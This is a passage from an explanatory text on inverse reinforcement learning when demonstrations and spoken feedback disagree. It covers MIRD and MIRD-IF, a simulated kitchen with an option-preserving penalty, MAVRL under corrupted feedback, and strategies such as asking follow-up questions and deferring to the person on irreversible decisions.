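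Still, reports are useful if the observer assumes that such failures are rare. Suppose G is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, β has the wrong sign in 5% of experts, and 5% of reports have the wrong sign, independently. If the actions and the report agree, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.3%, so agreement is strong evidence about the reward. If they disagree, exactly one is wrong and each is equally likely to be, so the observer knows that an assumption has failed but not which one. The 5% figures are also normative assumptions, but they are much weaker than assuming that everyone is rational or that everyone is honest.

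### Retreating to a broader distribution

If the observer can't tell which source is wrong, the safest response may be to keep both possibilities open. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* proposes doing this with Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). It starts with two finished reward functions, for example one fitted to Alice's choices and one to her statements, and draws samples from a new distribution:

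1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. A share b of them comes from a robot that follows the first reward function, and the rest come from one that follows the second.
3. Use maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward function that reproduces the average behaviour in this set.
4. Repeat with a new b, and keep all the resulting reward functions.

The method mixes behaviours instead of averaging reward values. The researchers chose it by asking what a robot would need from a distribution if it had to act now, avoid closing off options and learn more later. They list four desiderata:

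1. **Independent errors.** Each source may be right about some values and wrong about others, so the distribution should include every combination of the two sources' values.
2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. Flights are available for $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. Her statement favours the last and her history the first, but the distribution should also include rewards that favour the two in between.
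3. **Informativeness.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally common, even if one source uses larger numbers.

MIRD satisfies the last two criteria but not the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") mixes behaviours from every combination of the sources' values, not just from the two original reward functions. It satisfies the first, second and fourth criteria, but only a weak version of the third.

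MIRD also guarantees that a robot following any one of the sampled reward functions will get a true return at least as high as the worse of the two original reward functions would have given it. The rewards are weighted sums of features, and the robot's average features are a mixture of those from the two original behaviours, so its return lies between theirs. The guarantee applies in the environment where the mixing took place. It doesn't cover a robot that maximises the average of the sampled rewards, which is how Bayesian IRL usually chooses a policy.

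The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. To protect its options, the robot subtracts a penalty from the value of each action:

penalty = λ × average over R of max(Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s, a), 0)

The average is over the reward functions in the distribution, so an action gets a high penalty if it makes many of them harder to satisfy than waiting would.

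In one test, the first source valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, the second valued toast at 3 and cake at 0, and both valued pasta at 1. In another, both sources favoured cake, with values of 1 and about 0.1. The table compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with a Gaussian posterior like the one in Alice's example.

| Sources | Gaussian posterior | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favours cake, the other toast | Keeps the flour | Makes dough | Keeps the flour |
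| Both favour cake | Doesn't make cake | Makes cake | Makes cake |

The first row shows the trade-off between caution and informativeness. If each source exaggerated the value of the option it ranks highest, cake and toast could both be worth 0 and pasta would be best, so the robot should keep the flour. MIRD excludes this possibility because pasta isn't the best option under either source. A robot using MIRD therefore starts on the dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. Whether this is sensible or reckless depends on how likely it is that both sources are wrong, which MIRD can't determine.

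The Gaussian posterior does badly in the second test because its standard deviation is still 0.71. With a mean of 0.55, it gives a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, although both sources are evidence that she likes it. The formula is too confident when the sources disagree, and this test shows that it can also be too cautious when they agree.

In a further test, one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot was supposed to make dough and stop. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to simply follow the source with the larger value, but they sometimes did nothing because the IRL step can give dough a negative value. These toy experiments, with five runs per setting, illustrate the trade-off well but don't show that MIRD would work in a real kitchen.

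### What corrupted feedback did to MAVRL

MAVRL doesn't do this, but other kinds of feedback might compensate for a bad one. Baur and colleagues tested this by corrupting the feedback without adjusting the model to account for it. They made preferences almost random and ratings and stops unreliable, and they used demonstrations from an expert with β = 0.1 while the model assumed β = 10. The table gives the returns of the model trained on all four kinds of feedback, scaled as before.

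| Corrupted feedback | Grid with a cliff | Grid with a sparse reward | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Preferences | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The full model kept at least 90% of its return when preferences, ratings or stops were corrupted. Models trained on a single source usually lost much more. For example, corrupting the preferences on the sparse grid reduced the preference-only model's return from 80 to 20. When demonstrations were corrupted, the full model kept only 38% of its return on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse grid, but 77% on the trap grid. Each figure averages ten runs, and the standard errors for corrupted demonstrations range from 9 to 17 points, so these losses are rough estimates.

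The bad demonstration misled the model. In the main experiments, clean preferences and ratings alone scored 91.9, 82.3 and 90.0 on the three grids, so deleting the demonstration and using only those two sources would probably have been much better than keeping it.

The error in β is part of the explanation. On the small map, an expert with β = 0.1 who prefers to go right still goes left 48% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 10 counts each of those trips as 8,100 to 1 in favour of H3 over H1, as in the earlier example. If the learner instead allowed for a careless expert by giving β = 0.1 and β = 10 equal probability, one trip to the left would favour H3 by only 3.2 to 1.

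The experiment's design also gave the demonstration unusual influence. The grids had 64 preferences, whose random errors could partly cancel out, but only one demonstration, which MAVRL's averaging overweighted. Actions therefore dominated at least partly because of MAVRL and its settings, and a different method might be less vulnerable.

These tests are also a poor guide to cases like Alice's, because most of the corruption was random noise, which other evidence can outweigh. If Alice always gives in to cake, or always asks for toast in front of her friends, more evidence of the same kind will only make the model more confident in its mistake.

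### What to do when the sources disagree

Before combining the demonstrations and the feedback, the builder should check how well each predicts the other and where they disagree. Disagreements in one place suggest a missing concept or a false belief, while disagreements everywhere suggest the wrong noise levels or a misunderstanding about what the feedback means. If the expert makes a choice that is impossible under the model, Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot immediately return to a safe baseline policy.

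If there is no obvious mistake to fix, the next step is to increase the assumed noise. In Alice's example, multiplying both standard deviations by 2.1 makes the gap of 3 about one standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates. The posterior for cake then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so 0 and 3 are both plausible values, each about one standard deviation from the mean.

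However, its peak is still at 1.5, a value neither source supports. It may be better to model each source as having some chance of being useless. Suppose that chance is 10%, and a useless source is equally likely to give any value from −10 to 10. If the sources differ by 3, there is a 72% chance that both are sound, so the compromise remains plausible. If they differ by 6, that chance falls to 0.3% and the posterior has two peaks, one near each source's value. Alice then probably either likes cake a lot or doesn't care for it.

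The observer can then ask a follow-up question whose likely answer depends on what caused the contradiction. Asking Alice "do you want toast?" in private, rather than in front of the same friends, would test whether she was trying to impress them. Asking what she would like the robot to buy for next week would reduce the effect of temptation. For a strange demonstration, the observer could ask whether the expert was teaching and which other options they had noticed. These questions usually take less effort than another demonstration, and the answers can be used to correct the likelihood itself.

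If the conflict remains, the robot should defer to the person on any decision where the difference matters and the result is hard to reverse. It can keep working in the meantime. For example, if cake and toast are the only plausible choices, it can make the dough and ask Alice before taking the next step.
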